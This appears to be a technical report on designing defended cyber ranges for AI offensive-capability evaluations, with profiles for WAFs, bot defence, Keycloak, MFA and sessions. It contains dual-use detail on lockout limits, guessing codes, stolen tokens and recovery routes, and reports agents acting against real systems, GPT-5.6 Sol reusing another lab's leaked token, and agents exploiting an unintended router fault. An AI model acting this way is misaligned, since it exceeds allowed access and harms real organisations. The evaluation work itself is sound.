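# Building realistic authentication and perimeter defences into AI cyber evaluations

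## AI cyber tests and the defences they have left out

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their models, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They usually test an agent, an AI model running in a loop with tools so that it can act on a computer or network over many steps. The evaluators give the agent a target and an objective, and record how far it gets. Governments and companies use the results to judge what attackers could soon do with similar models. The targets are imitations, and most have lacked protections that an attacker would meet at an ordinary company, such as a login that needs more than a password or a security team that reads the alerts. How much a good score means depends heavily on which protections were missing.

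### Puzzles and ranges

The simpler kind of test is the capture-the-flag puzzle (CTF), which evaluators borrowed from human hacking contests. Its author hides a short string of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program, a website or an encryption scheme. An agent must submit the right string to solve the puzzle and gets no credit for coming close, so scoring is easy and hard to dispute. Most puzzles exercise one skill at a time, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four difficulty levels. The lowest needs a technical background but little security experience, and the highest, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, corresponds to ten or more years in the field.

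The best models can now solve most of the puzzles used to test them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 73% success rate at that level. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI had deliberately kept the model's budget small.

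Solving separate puzzles also differs from carrying out an attack, which can take dozens of steps across many machines, each depending on earlier ones. *CyScenarioBench*, a test of whole attack scenarios from another evaluator, Irregular, starts from the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that task-only tests understate operational risk, but the failure it describes seems to suggest that they overstate what a model can do in a real operation. In either case, puzzle scores are a poor measure of that ability.

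A cyber range is an isolated, simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. In the ranges AISI uses to test AI models, experts set up machines, services and vulnerabilities so that one weakness leads to the next. The agent succeeds if it reaches the end, for instance by taking control of the network or copying a guarded database. Because few runs get that far, evaluators also count the steps completed. AISI points out that when an agent stalls, evaluators cannot tell from the step count whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

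Evaluators have known for some time that their tests lacked defences. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the faults of CTFs, and described an approach to building ranges that included defensive tooling. About seventeen months later, AISI wrote that its ranges still lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, so adding the defences seems to have taken much longer than planning them.

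### One login, from the internet to the application

When an employee at home opens her company's expenses application in a browser, her request first reaches the web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests and blocks those that match attack rules. It checks the address, the headers and anything the visitor typed into a form. An ordinary request for the login page passes, but the WAF should block a request with database commands in a form field. Without a WAF, every request goes straight to the application's code, so an agent can send thousands of malformed inputs and study the error messages that come back.

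Bot defence tries to tell automated visitors from people, and challenges, slows or blocks the automated ones. It uses signs such as the reputation of the network address, the pace of requests and the way the browser runs a small test script. This matters a great deal for AI agents because they are automated visitors. Without bot defence, a site treats a plain script the same as a browser, and an agent can try passwords at machine speed unless a control deeper in the system stops it.

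In most modern set-ups, the application sends the browser to an identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and issues the tokens other systems accept as proof of login. The identity provider compares the password with its own record and checks that the account is active and has not had too many failed attempts. Many identity providers also consider the device and location. In a range without an identity provider, each application keeps its own list of passwords or has no login at all. The attacker faces separate logins of uneven quality, and nobody can shut a stolen account out of every application in one step. Leaving out the identity provider does not make the range easier in every respect, because it also removes a target that would give the attacker access to all the applications that trust it.

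After entering a correct password, the employee must pass multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof, such as a code, an approval on a phone or a hardware-bound key. MFA is meant to stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password alone. In a range without it, an agent that finds a password in a configuration file can log in to the account immediately. Credential theft is a common step in range attack chains, and it is much more useful there than against a company that enforces MFA everywhere.

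After a user passes the login checks, the identity provider issues a signed token that states who she is, which application the token is for and when it expires. The application verifies the token and starts a session. Her browser then sends a session token with every request, so she doesn't have to log in each time. Anyone else who holds that session token can impersonate her, so careful companies keep sessions short and can revoke them. A range without these controls may have sessions that never expire, or applications that trust any request from inside the network, and an agent with one foothold can keep using it for the rest of the run.

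Last, the application itself checks whether the user may see the record requested. An employee may read her own expenses but not the finance director's. If the developers left out that check, someone using even the most junior account in the company can read all of the data.

Real companies arrange these defences in different ways. One product often serves as both WAF and bot defence. The identity provider is often a cloud service outside the company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that most organisations rely on such services.

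AISI's ranges have mostly left out the defences an attacker must get past to enter a network. They start with the attacker already inside, which security testers call assumed breach. This is one choice of starting position, meaning the access, credentials and knowledge the agent has when a run begins. Testers of human-run defences make the same choice for good reasons, but such a test doesn't show whether the agent could have got in. It can still involve logins, since applications inside a network may require them too.

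### Automatic defences, active defenders and model safeguards

All the checks in that login act automatically, as does endpoint protection, which is software that detects and blocks malicious activity on a computer. An active defender, by contrast, is a person or AI system that watches the network during the test and responds to the attack, perhaps by disconnecting a machine or resetting a password. A range can easily have automatic defences without an active defender. If endpoint protection raises an alert and nobody reads it, the agent may lose one tool and carry on with another.

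Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that an AI developer places on the model itself. AISI mentions training a model to decline harmful requests, classifiers, monitoring of use and banning users. Defences are the protections of the target network. Evaluators often report that they tested a model "with safeguards disabled", which a reader may take to mean that the target was unprotected. Evaluators disable safeguards to measure the most a model can do. CAISI (2026) did so for the American models it compared with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a joint assessment with AISI, and noted that the public versions of those American models have their safeguards on.

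Any combination of the three is possible. In December 2026, AISI published results from a hardened range called Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that endpoint protection was on, nobody responded to incidents and the models' safeguards were off.

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones is the best example of the gap between a test network and a real one, because AISI has used it on many models and has been fairly explicit about what it lacks. It simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and gives the objective as taking sensitive data from a protected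 internal database, while AISI's April report describes the objective as full network takeover. The agent was a standard one that had the attack tools of Kali Linux (a version of Linux for security testing) and could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. Results have changed quickly since then.

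| Model | When reported | Runs completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's first report on the model | 2 of 10 | Axios, Digital Watch |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, updated August | 1 of 10 | CAISI |

Both figures for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, come from AISI. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeat the count of 2 in 10 from AISI's first report. In May AISI gave 3 in 10 from its latest testing, without commenting on the change. The difference of one run matters little, because with 3 successes in 10 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

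That interval also means that Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, judging by these counts alone. There is some evidence that the improvement is real, since the newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier one had never done. CAISI reports that by August four publicly released closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the parameters private) had solved The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

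AISI listed differences between the range used for the April result and real networks. The range had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts. Even with no defenders to respond, a penalty would have given the agent a reason to avoid detection. Without one, its success rate reflects a style of attack that might fail on a monitored network. CAISI adds that the range contains an intentional attack path, a route to the objective that its builders planted. This guarantees that a solution exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

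AISI therefore drew a narrow conclusion in April, that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given network access. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This seems right to us, but the reports give too little detail about the defences. AISI called the simulated company weakly defended in April and its ranges undefended in May, and neither term identifies the controls that were running. A defence profile, which is a written list of every defence in a range with its version and settings, would identify them.

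Neither report included a comparison that would show how much the missing defences matter. For that, an evaluator needs two sets of runs that differ only in whether the defences are on. The April and May counts for The Last Ones come only from runs without them.

### RAND's case for active defenders

The research organisation RAND reached a similar view of passive targets from a 2025 study in which people attempted CTF challenges. The participants were novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of them in security. They had up to eight hours and had help from the leading AI models of that August, used as chatbots. The help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

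Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then reran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the company's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The researchers wrote plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Once, a model found and used progress another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money.

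The title's claim about novices needs qualifying because the human participants were in the 2025 study, while the researchers operated the agent themselves in the re-test. That a novice could do the same is an inference from how little the prompts contained. The inference is plausible, though Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installing and running Claude Code may still put some people off.

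Sperisen and colleagues argue from these results that offensive evaluations must go beyond CTFs and passive vulnerable systems and include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. One of their reasons is that CTFs no longer separate strong models from weaker ones, and they cite AISI's report on Mythos Preview for the expectation that undefended ranges will also stop doing so. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, which a test with only an attacker cannot measure. RAND did not run a test with defenders, so the study supports the need for one but does not show how the agents would have fared. Sperisen and colleagues expect such tests to be much more complex and expensive to build, and the results to depend on how good the defenders are.

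## Deciding which defences to include and how strictly to set them

Every defence in a range takes money and time to set up and can break, so an evaluator has to leave some out. The best way to choose which to include is to start from the claim the test is meant to support. "The agent can hack a company" is too vague to design for. Narrower claims are that an agent can break in from the internet, that it can spread once inside, or that it can use a stolen password. Each needs its own starting position and defences.

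### From the claim to the test

To test whether an agent can break in from the internet, evaluators should start it outside, with the company's public web address and no account. The range then needs everything between the internet and a first foothold: the WAF, bot defence, the identity provider with MFA, and public-facing software with about as many missing patches as a real company's.

A campaign from September 2026 suggests that the login and the application both need protection. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes how AI agents attacked universities in East Asia, based on Amazon's reconstruction from the attackers' server. The agents took about 11 minutes to find and exploit an unknown flaw in an exposed medical-imaging application, which gave them a way into a university network. On another server, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six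 hours and never got in. A test that defended only the login would have missed the route that worked. The human operator supplied the connection that the agents used to reach further machines, so the campaign is weaker evidence that agents can break in and then spread without help.

To test whether an agent can spread through a network, the evaluation should start it on one ordinary employee's machine, with that employee's rights. The network must have endpoint protection, firewalls between subnets, internal logins and limits on administrator accounts. The evaluation can leave out the web application firewall and bot defence at the edge, because the attack never crosses them.

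For the claim about a stolen password, the agent starts outside with a valid username and password for one junior account, but without the second factor. The identity provider matters most, along with MFA, lockout after failed attempts, session limits and bot defence on the login page. The application's own permission checks must also work, because they determine what a junior account can access. Evaluators also have to decide who responds when the system asks an employee to approve a login on her phone. Ghanem, who designed ranges at AISI, said in 2025 that AISI did not evaluate attacks that go through a network's users. Without simulated users, an evaluation tests only the technical part of MFA.

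An agent's starting position includes what it knows as well as what it can access, and knowledge can matter as much as a defence does. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested breaking into web applications and spreading from a foothold separately, and varied what the agent was told while keeping the targets the same. The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks when it knew only the target's address, and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the spreading tasks, hints raised its score from 31.7% to 46.3%.

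The description should also cover tools. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because a real attacker would have it. It tightened the controls after agents acted against real people and systems, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. An agent without internet access can't look up a new vulnerability report, so its test is harder than the real task in that respect.

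### What assumed breach removes

Ghanem started inside the network because attackers have many ways to get initial access, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do once it had that access. Starting inside also saves money, because if most runs end at the perimeter, evaluators learn very little from the rest of the network they paid for.

However, assumed breach removes the WAF, the bot defence and the external login from the test, along with any staff who might have spotted a suspicious email. It also removes the alerts that a break-in would have set off, so an active defender starts with less warning than a real security team might have had.

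Agents in AISI's hardened range Zero Energy were meant to begin outside the network, with no login credentials, and compromise the external machines first. Help Net Security reports that a fault in the router's configuration let them reach protected internal services directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models had "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise". The defences on the external machines were therefore not really tested, so the result is good evidence of the agents' ability to spread through a network but weak evidence of their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

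### Which defences belong in the range

A workable rule is to include a defence in the range if it lies on a plausible route to the objective. Builders can leave out laptop disk encryption, for example, because it protects against thieves and is not on any route a remote agent would take. To apply the rule, builders write down the objective, sketch the routes an attacker might take and note which control the attacker would meet at each step. Irregular structures its CyScenarioBench scenarios similarly, using attack trees that record each step's preconditions and constraints.

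The rule's weak point is the word "plausible", because builders can only list routes they have thought of. The models in Zero Energy found routes that AISI had not placed there, and the systems Liu and colleagues tested found flaws outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in a popular application. It seems sensible to include a defence when in doubt, and to revise the list after reading logs from some trial runs.

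Defences that only raise alerts are harder to decide on. Read literally, the rule excludes them because an alert doesn't stop an attacker by itself. Excluding them is right when nobody responds to alerts, but real security teams sometimes do. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises in which testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked organisations to probe their security. The testers gained domain-level access, roughly control of the central account system, at both organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

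An alerting defence should therefore count as on the route when something in the test acts on its alerts, such as an active defender or an automatic rule that disconnects a machine. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment that runs the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders. In some of Liu and colleagues' ranges, a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans.

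A detection tool may still be worth installing as a measuring instrument even if nothing will act on its alerts. Ghanem wanted defensive tooling deployed realistically so that AISI could see whether an agent triggered it, and said that a model's ability to avoid being caught was probably the first thing he would check. The time of the first alert shows how far an agent had got before a security team could have noticed it, but not what the agent would have done if the team had responded. Evaluators should record such a tool as monitoring only, because readers who see it listed among the defences may assume it could have stopped the agent.

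### A planted path or none

A planted path guarantees that a solution exists, so an agent's failure on it is evidence about the agent. Builders can also score partial progress along the path.

The planted attack path may bypass the defences. Suppose a company enforces MFA on every account except one forgotten service account, and the path runs through that account. Every successful agent gets in without facing MFA, yet the evaluator can truthfully report that MFA was on. Real companies do have forgotten accounts, so the path is realistic enough, but the result doesn't show whether agents can get past MFA. Builders can avoid this problem by listing the defence an agent faces at each step and making claims only about the defences listed. A human expert should then complete the path with every defence on, to confirm that it can still be solved.

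A planted path also affects scoring. In Liu and colleagues' web tests, an agent gets credit only if the weakness it exploits matches one on the reference list. Their spreading tests check for a marker that the agent leaves on each machine it takes over, so any route counts. The second method seems better for a range with defences, because evaluators want to know about unexpected ways past them.

Solving a range without a planted path is more impressive, but failures are harder to interpret. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have told whether the model was too weak or the task was impossible.

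Irregular has the same problem with FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted vulnerabilities. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in Elite, the top category. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%), and GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard. This may be chance, but difficulty is hard to grade when nobody has laid out a solution in advance.

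Evaluators who expect most runs to fail should probably plant a path through the defences, because a failure then shows that the model did not find or use a route that existed. Those who expect success learn more without a planted path, but they still have to trace how each successful run got through, since a builder's mistake, such as the router fault in Zero Energy, can create an unintended one.

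### Where strict settings matter most

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which stages of an attack need the most careful defences. It uses a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical kinds of attack. For each stage, they assess how much time, effort and specialist knowledge human attackers have needed, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They aim their tests at stages that have been demanding for humans and that AI could make much easier. The tests should imitate real conditions, including security controls, and measure how much the model reduces those demands.

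Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing evaluations paid too little attention to avoiding detection and keeping access. Their own 50 challenges included some with detection software running. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now very old and solved only 12 of the 50, but one comparison is still useful. The model found a hidden file without being detected in 50% of attempts when it could see how a simple detector worked, and in 5% when it could not. Against Wazuh, a full endpoint protection product, it succeeded in 10% of attempts in both cases. A defence profile should therefore record what the agent knows about the defences.

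The framework can underrate defences that matter against AI agents, because it starts from how much each defence hinders human attackers. Bot defence barely hinders a person at a keyboard, so the framework would rank it low, though it may be a serious obstacle to an AI agent. Builders should separately check for defences that treat machines and people differently.

How much difficulty a defence adds also depends on the network around it. A firewall between subnets would add little in a network of three machines, all of them vulnerable. Ghanem complained that most CTFs run only Linux and make every machine visible to every other. They rarely contain serious red herrings or need much reconnaissance, both of which he called boring for human players but very informative about models. Of the 156 machines in Liu and colleagues' ranges, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack, and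 the agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

### A profile for a 300-person company

Consider a fictional engineering firm with 300 staff. It has a customer portal on the internet, an expenses application that staff also use from home, and an internal Windows network with a file server that holds product designs. The claim to be tested is that an agent can break in from the internet and copy the designs. The agent starts outside with the portal's address and standard attack tools, but with no account, no internet access and no information about the defences. The firm's defence profile could look like this:

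| Defence | Basic setting | Hardened setting | Reason to include it | Known omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAF | Default rules, on the portal only | Rules tuned to the portal and the expenses application | Every web request from outside passes through it | Nobody adjusts the rules during a run |
| Bot defence | Limit on requests per address | Browser challenges, plus limits per account | The agent is an automated visitor | No live data on the reputation of addresses |
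| Identity provider | Covers the expenses application only | Covers all applications and checks device and location | It decides who gets in | Runs on a local server, not in the cloud |
| MFA | Phone codes, for logins from outside | Passkeys for all staff, hardware keys for administrators | It limits the use of a stolen password | No staff whom an attacker could trick |
| Session limits | 12 hours | 1 hour, with automatic revocation after an alert | A stolen session token bypasses the login | No employee reports a strange session |
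| Administrator accounts | Used on everyday laptops | Usable only from a dedicated workstation | They give access to the file server | No contractors or forgotten accounts |
| Internal network | Staff and servers in separate subnets | File server open to a few named machines; traffic signed or encrypted | The agent must cross it to reach the designs | 40 machines instead of several hundred |
| Endpoint protection | Default settings, laptops only | Blocking mode on every machine | It can stop attack tools after a break-in | Some Windows protections may not run in a virtual machine |
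| Patching | Two months behind | No known patch missing on the build date | Known flaws are a cheap way in | Patches stay frozen after the build date |
| Monitoring | Logs kept, nobody reads them | A serious alert disconnects the machine | Alerts count only if something acts on them | No human or AI defender |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real profile would add the product and version to every line. The basic column represents a firm that bought the usual products and left most of them at their default settings. The hardened column largely follows advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated after the Zero Energy result: passkeys (logins with a cryptographic key stored on a device) where possible, MFA elsewhere, protected administrator accounts and patching within hours.

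Testing only the hardened level would leave out many real companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. An agent's failure at the hardened level is therefore weak evidence that a firm with basic settings would be safe from it.

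Settings can also be too strict to be realistic. A web application firewall that blocks every unusual request will block customers too, and a real firm would soon loosen it. Builders can check for this by sending simulated staff and customers through the defences and counting how many can't get through.

The omissions column is probably the hardest to fill in, since some gaps only appear during construction. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The column should also note whether each omission makes the task easier or harder for the agent. In the fictional firm, the lack of a defender makes it easier, but the lack of staff makes it harder because the agent has nobody to deceive.

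Some of these omissions can be avoided, but doing so has drawbacks. For the 2026 Locked Shields cyber defence exercise, CyberDefenders (2026) built a simulation with a real cloud identity service that enforced login conditions, and a Windows network with separate tiers of administrator accounts. That simulation was for human teams. When the attacker is an AI agent, a live cloud service is harder to seal off from the internet than a local server.

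## Running an identity provider inside the test network

The fictional engineering firm's defence profile includes an identity provider, but the range's builders still have to choose which one. They can run Microsoft's Active Directory on the range's own servers, host an open-source provider such as Keycloak, open a real account with a cloud provider, or use an emulator of a cloud provider. The first three can all check a password properly, but they differ in what else they check at login. These other checks are where a range's login is most likely to fall short of a real company's.

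### Four ways to supply login

Active Directory (AD) holds the list of users and computers in a typical corporate Windows network. When an employee logs in, a server called a domain controller uses the Kerberos protocol to issue tickets to her computer. Other Windows services accept these tickets in place of her password, so she doesn't have to log in to each one (single sign-on). According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy had three AD forests (self-contained installations), one each for corporate systems, management and research.

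*Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a smaller network, a technology company with about 20 machines and one AD domain of 22 user accounts. An AI attacker could compromise it in a single session when nobody defended it. A military exercise with two organisations, each with its own forest, took several sessions, most of which ended in only partial compromise. The two exercises differed in many other ways, so the extra forest may not explain the different results.

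Active Directory (AD) reproduces a company's internal network better than its perimeter defences. On its own, AD doesn't require a second factor unless the company issues smart cards, and it doesn't score the risk of each login. Microsoft's product for detecting attacks on AD is separate and depends on Microsoft's cloud, so a sealed range can't use it.

Keycloak runs on a single server inside the range. Applications connect to it through the same standard protocols they use with the large cloud providers, so an agent meets the same kind of redirects and signed tokens. Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Configuring authentication*, from the manual for the company's supported version of Keycloak, covers passwords, one-time codes, passkeys and session limits. Keycloak can also accept Kerberos tickets, so an employee who has logged in to her computer does not have to log in again in the browser. However,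 it applies fixed rules that an administrator writes, and it has no built-in model of each user's normal logins.

A cloud tenant is one customer's separate area within a service such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. It is the only option with the vendor's real risk scoring, which can draw on logins at many other companies. It can also check whether a laptop is company-managed and up to date, if the builders enrol the range's machines. But a new tenant for invented staff has almost no login history, so its risk scores may differ from those at a firm that has used the service for years. The vendor can also change its detection between two runs without telling the evaluator. A tenant needs internet access, and the vendor's terms may restrict attacks on it.

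Emulators are mostly for software developers who want their application to receive a correctly formatted token without contacting the real service. Some issue a token to anyone who asks. An emulator is therefore useful for testing what an agent does with a cloud token it has stolen, but it is a poor test of whether the agent can log in.

| Option | Risk scoring | Device checks | Vendor's own detection | Best use |
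|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory | None | Knows which computers belong to the company | Separate product that needs the cloud | Spreading through a Windows network |
| Keycloak | None built in | Can require a certificate, but can't tell whether the laptop is healthy | None, though other tools can read its logs | Web logins and stolen passwords |
| Cloud tenant | Real, with little history to work from | Real, for enrolled machines | Real, but may change between runs | Claims about that particular service |
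| Emulator | Only what the builders write | Only what the builders write | None | Misuse of cloud tokens after login |

For the engineering firm, the sensible choice is probably AD for the office network and Keycloak in front of the web applications. The firm's hardened profile also checks device and location, which the builders can approximate by giving each company laptop a certificate and treating the office's addresses as trusted. Results from this set-up can support claims about passwords, codes, passkeys and sessions, but would provide little evidence about a company that relies on its cloud provider to detect unusual logins.

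### The build, from accounts to logs

The builders start with accounts and roles. The firm has 300 staff, and a script can create 300 accounts almost as easily as 20. The number of accounts matters because a larger company has more weak passwords and more people with access they no longer need. Portal customers should have their own realm (Keycloak's term for a separate set of users and settings) so that their accounts never work in staff applications.

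The next step is to set a password policy, which must be done before the script creates the accounts. A new realm has no password policy, and Red Hat notes that one added later does not apply to existing users. If the builder imports the staff first, their weak passwords will remain even though the settings page shows a strict policy. Keycloak can also reject passwords that appear on a list of common ones.

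Lockout after failed logins is also off by default, as Red Hat's *Chapter 16. Mitigating security threats* warns. Once an administrator turns it on, the default settings lock the account for one minute after each wrong password from the 30th, two minutes from the 60th, and so on up to 15 minutes. An agent that waits out each lockout and leaves a second between attempts can try about 200 passwords on one account in ten hours. The limit applies to each account separately, so the agent could make about 60,000 guesses across 300 accounts, twice as many as the agents in September's university campaign made without success. Blocking the guesses that lockout still allows requires bot defence or a limit per network address.

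Red Hat points out that a very low lockout threshold lets an attacker deliberately lock staff out by entering wrong passwords. In a range, this could also stop the scripted employees whose activity the test depends on. While an account is temporarily locked, Keycloak shows the same error as for a wrong password, so neither the agent nor an evaluator who reads only the agent's transcript can tell the two apart.

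Keycloak applies the same lockout settings to passwords and one-time codes. A contributor to the online discussion *Proposal* complained that this makes it hard to be strict about codes without making it easy to lock people out, and mentioned a customer who had left lockout off because the company was "using MFA anyway". Without lockout, an agent that has the password can keep guessing codes, so MFA is much weaker than it appears.

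MFA enrolment should be complete before the agent starts. Keycloak's standard login asks for a code only if the user has already set up MFA. If the administrator makes the code compulsory, a user who hasn't enrolled does so during login, right after entering the password, so an agent with a stolen password could register its own device. Real companies have new staff who haven't enrolled yet, so a builder may leave one such account on purpose, but the defence profile should list it as a planted path.

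The builders can then connect the applications. For each one, they should list the exact web addresses to which Keycloak may return a user after login. By default, a token for any application carries all of the user's permissions, so unless the builders limit it, a token stolen from the expenses application could also give access to the design files. Encryption is easy to miss because Keycloak, for convenience during set-up, accepts unencrypted connections over private network addresses by default, and a range may have only private addresses. Unless the builders require encryption, an agent that can watch network traffic may be able to read passwords and tokens.

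An application can require the second factor again before a sensitive action. It makes this request in the login page's URL, which the user could alter, so Red Hat encourages applications to check in the returned token which level of login the user completed. A home-made range application may well skip this check, which would let a user avoid the second factor by editing the URL.

Token and session lifetimes matter more in long runs. By default, Keycloak limits a single sign-on session to ten hours. In Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so under that default a session stolen early would expire before a typical run ended. The limit would not affect a two-hour run.

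Shortening one application's session does not by itself force users to log in again. Defense Unicorns' *Keycloak Session Management* describes a case where the application's session expires after five idle minutes while the realm session has an hour to run. The user's old access token stops working, but her browser can get a new one without a password until the realm session ends. The firm's one-hour limit therefore has to apply to the realm. Builders should also check for offline tokens, which let an application act while the user is away. Red Hat's *Managing user sessions* explains that these expire only if they go unused, unless the administrator sets a maximum lifetime. Without that maximum, an agent can keep a token valid indefinitely by continuing to use it.

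Programs need accounts as well. The firm's nightly backup can't approve a prompt on a phone, so its service account has no MFA. Red Hat prefers that such a program prove its identity with its own certificate. Builders should give each service account only the access its job requires, or record any extra access as part of the planted path.

Account recovery is easy to leave out of a range because simulated employees don't lose their phones. Real companies need recovery routes, and agents look for them. OpenAI reports that during an AISI evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed online, and tried to get in through account recovery. Keycloak can email users a password reset link, so anyone who controls the mailbox can reset the password. From version 26.3.0, it also supports printed recovery codes as a second factor, though they are off by default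 in new realms (Keycloak, 2025). If the range has no help desk and no recovery route, the profile should list both omissions, since they make the agent's task harder than it would be at a real firm.

The logs have to go to a machine that the agent can't reach. They should cover successful logins, enrolments and resets as well as failures. Keycloak records the network address behind each failed login, but if a web application firewall sits in front of it, that address may be the firewall's own unless the builders configure the firewall to pass on the original. Evaluators can also use the logs to establish what the agent did. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, scores AI models in a live Active Directory environment using network traffic and the logs of machines and domain controllers, rather than the models' own reports.

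### MFA without people

The identity provider and the employee's phone share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to compute a one-time code. The provider checks that the two codes match. A range can replace the phone with a small program on a separate machine. When codes change every 30 seconds, Keycloak by default accepts each one for up to 90 seconds to allow for small differences between clocks, and it rejects reused codes.

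The harder part is getting the code to the scripted employee, a program that opens applications and does office work as a person would. If that program runs on the employee's computer and fetches codes over the network, an agent that takes over the computer can fetch them too. It is better to control the computer from outside, using the software that runs the virtual machines to send keystrokes as if someone were typing. The office computer then has no connection to the simulated phone. An agent that controls the computer can still watch the employee type a code, as a real attacker could.

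Browser testing tools can simulate passkeys with a virtual authenticator, which creates the cryptographic key and signs the login challenge in software. The browser still ties the key to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't use it, which is much of the strength of passkeys. The fingerprint or PIN check is only a setting that makes the authenticator report success. A virtual authenticator also has no manufacturer's certificate to prove its model. If the firm's policy allows only certain models of hardware key, builders have to relax that policy or add a test certificate, and should record which they did.

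Keycloak needs an add-on or a small custom service to send approval prompts, and answering them takes a scripted employee who can tell her own logins from a stranger's. The script can record when it starts a login and approve the prompt that follows, but it shouldn't do so instantly. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, approving a prompt from the MFA product Duo added nearly 8 seconds to a login on average.

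Scripted employees should occasionally fail to log in, too. If they never do, every failed login in the logs belongs to the agent, which makes an active defender's job unrealistically easy. About 44% of the survey respondents in that study had experienced at least one failed Duo login, but that figure isn't a failure rate per login, so builders have to choose one themselves.

### How an approval rule can decide the result

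The script also needs a rule for prompts the employee did not expect. Suppose an agent has an employee's password but not her phone. Each time it enters the password, she receives a prompt, and the agent gets in if she approves even one. If the script approves each unexpected prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in 20 prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20.

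The script can also report refused prompts. *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), from WA SOC, Western Australia's government security centre, passes on advice that staff should report prompts they refuse. It also notes that an MFA check comes after the password check. An unexpected prompt therefore suggests that someone else has the password. The last column of the table assumes that the firm blocks the account after three refusals.

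| Unexpected prompts approved | Agent gets in within 20 prompts | Agent gets in if three refusals block the account |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 2% | 33% of runs | 6% of runs |
| 10% | 88% of runs | 27% of runs |

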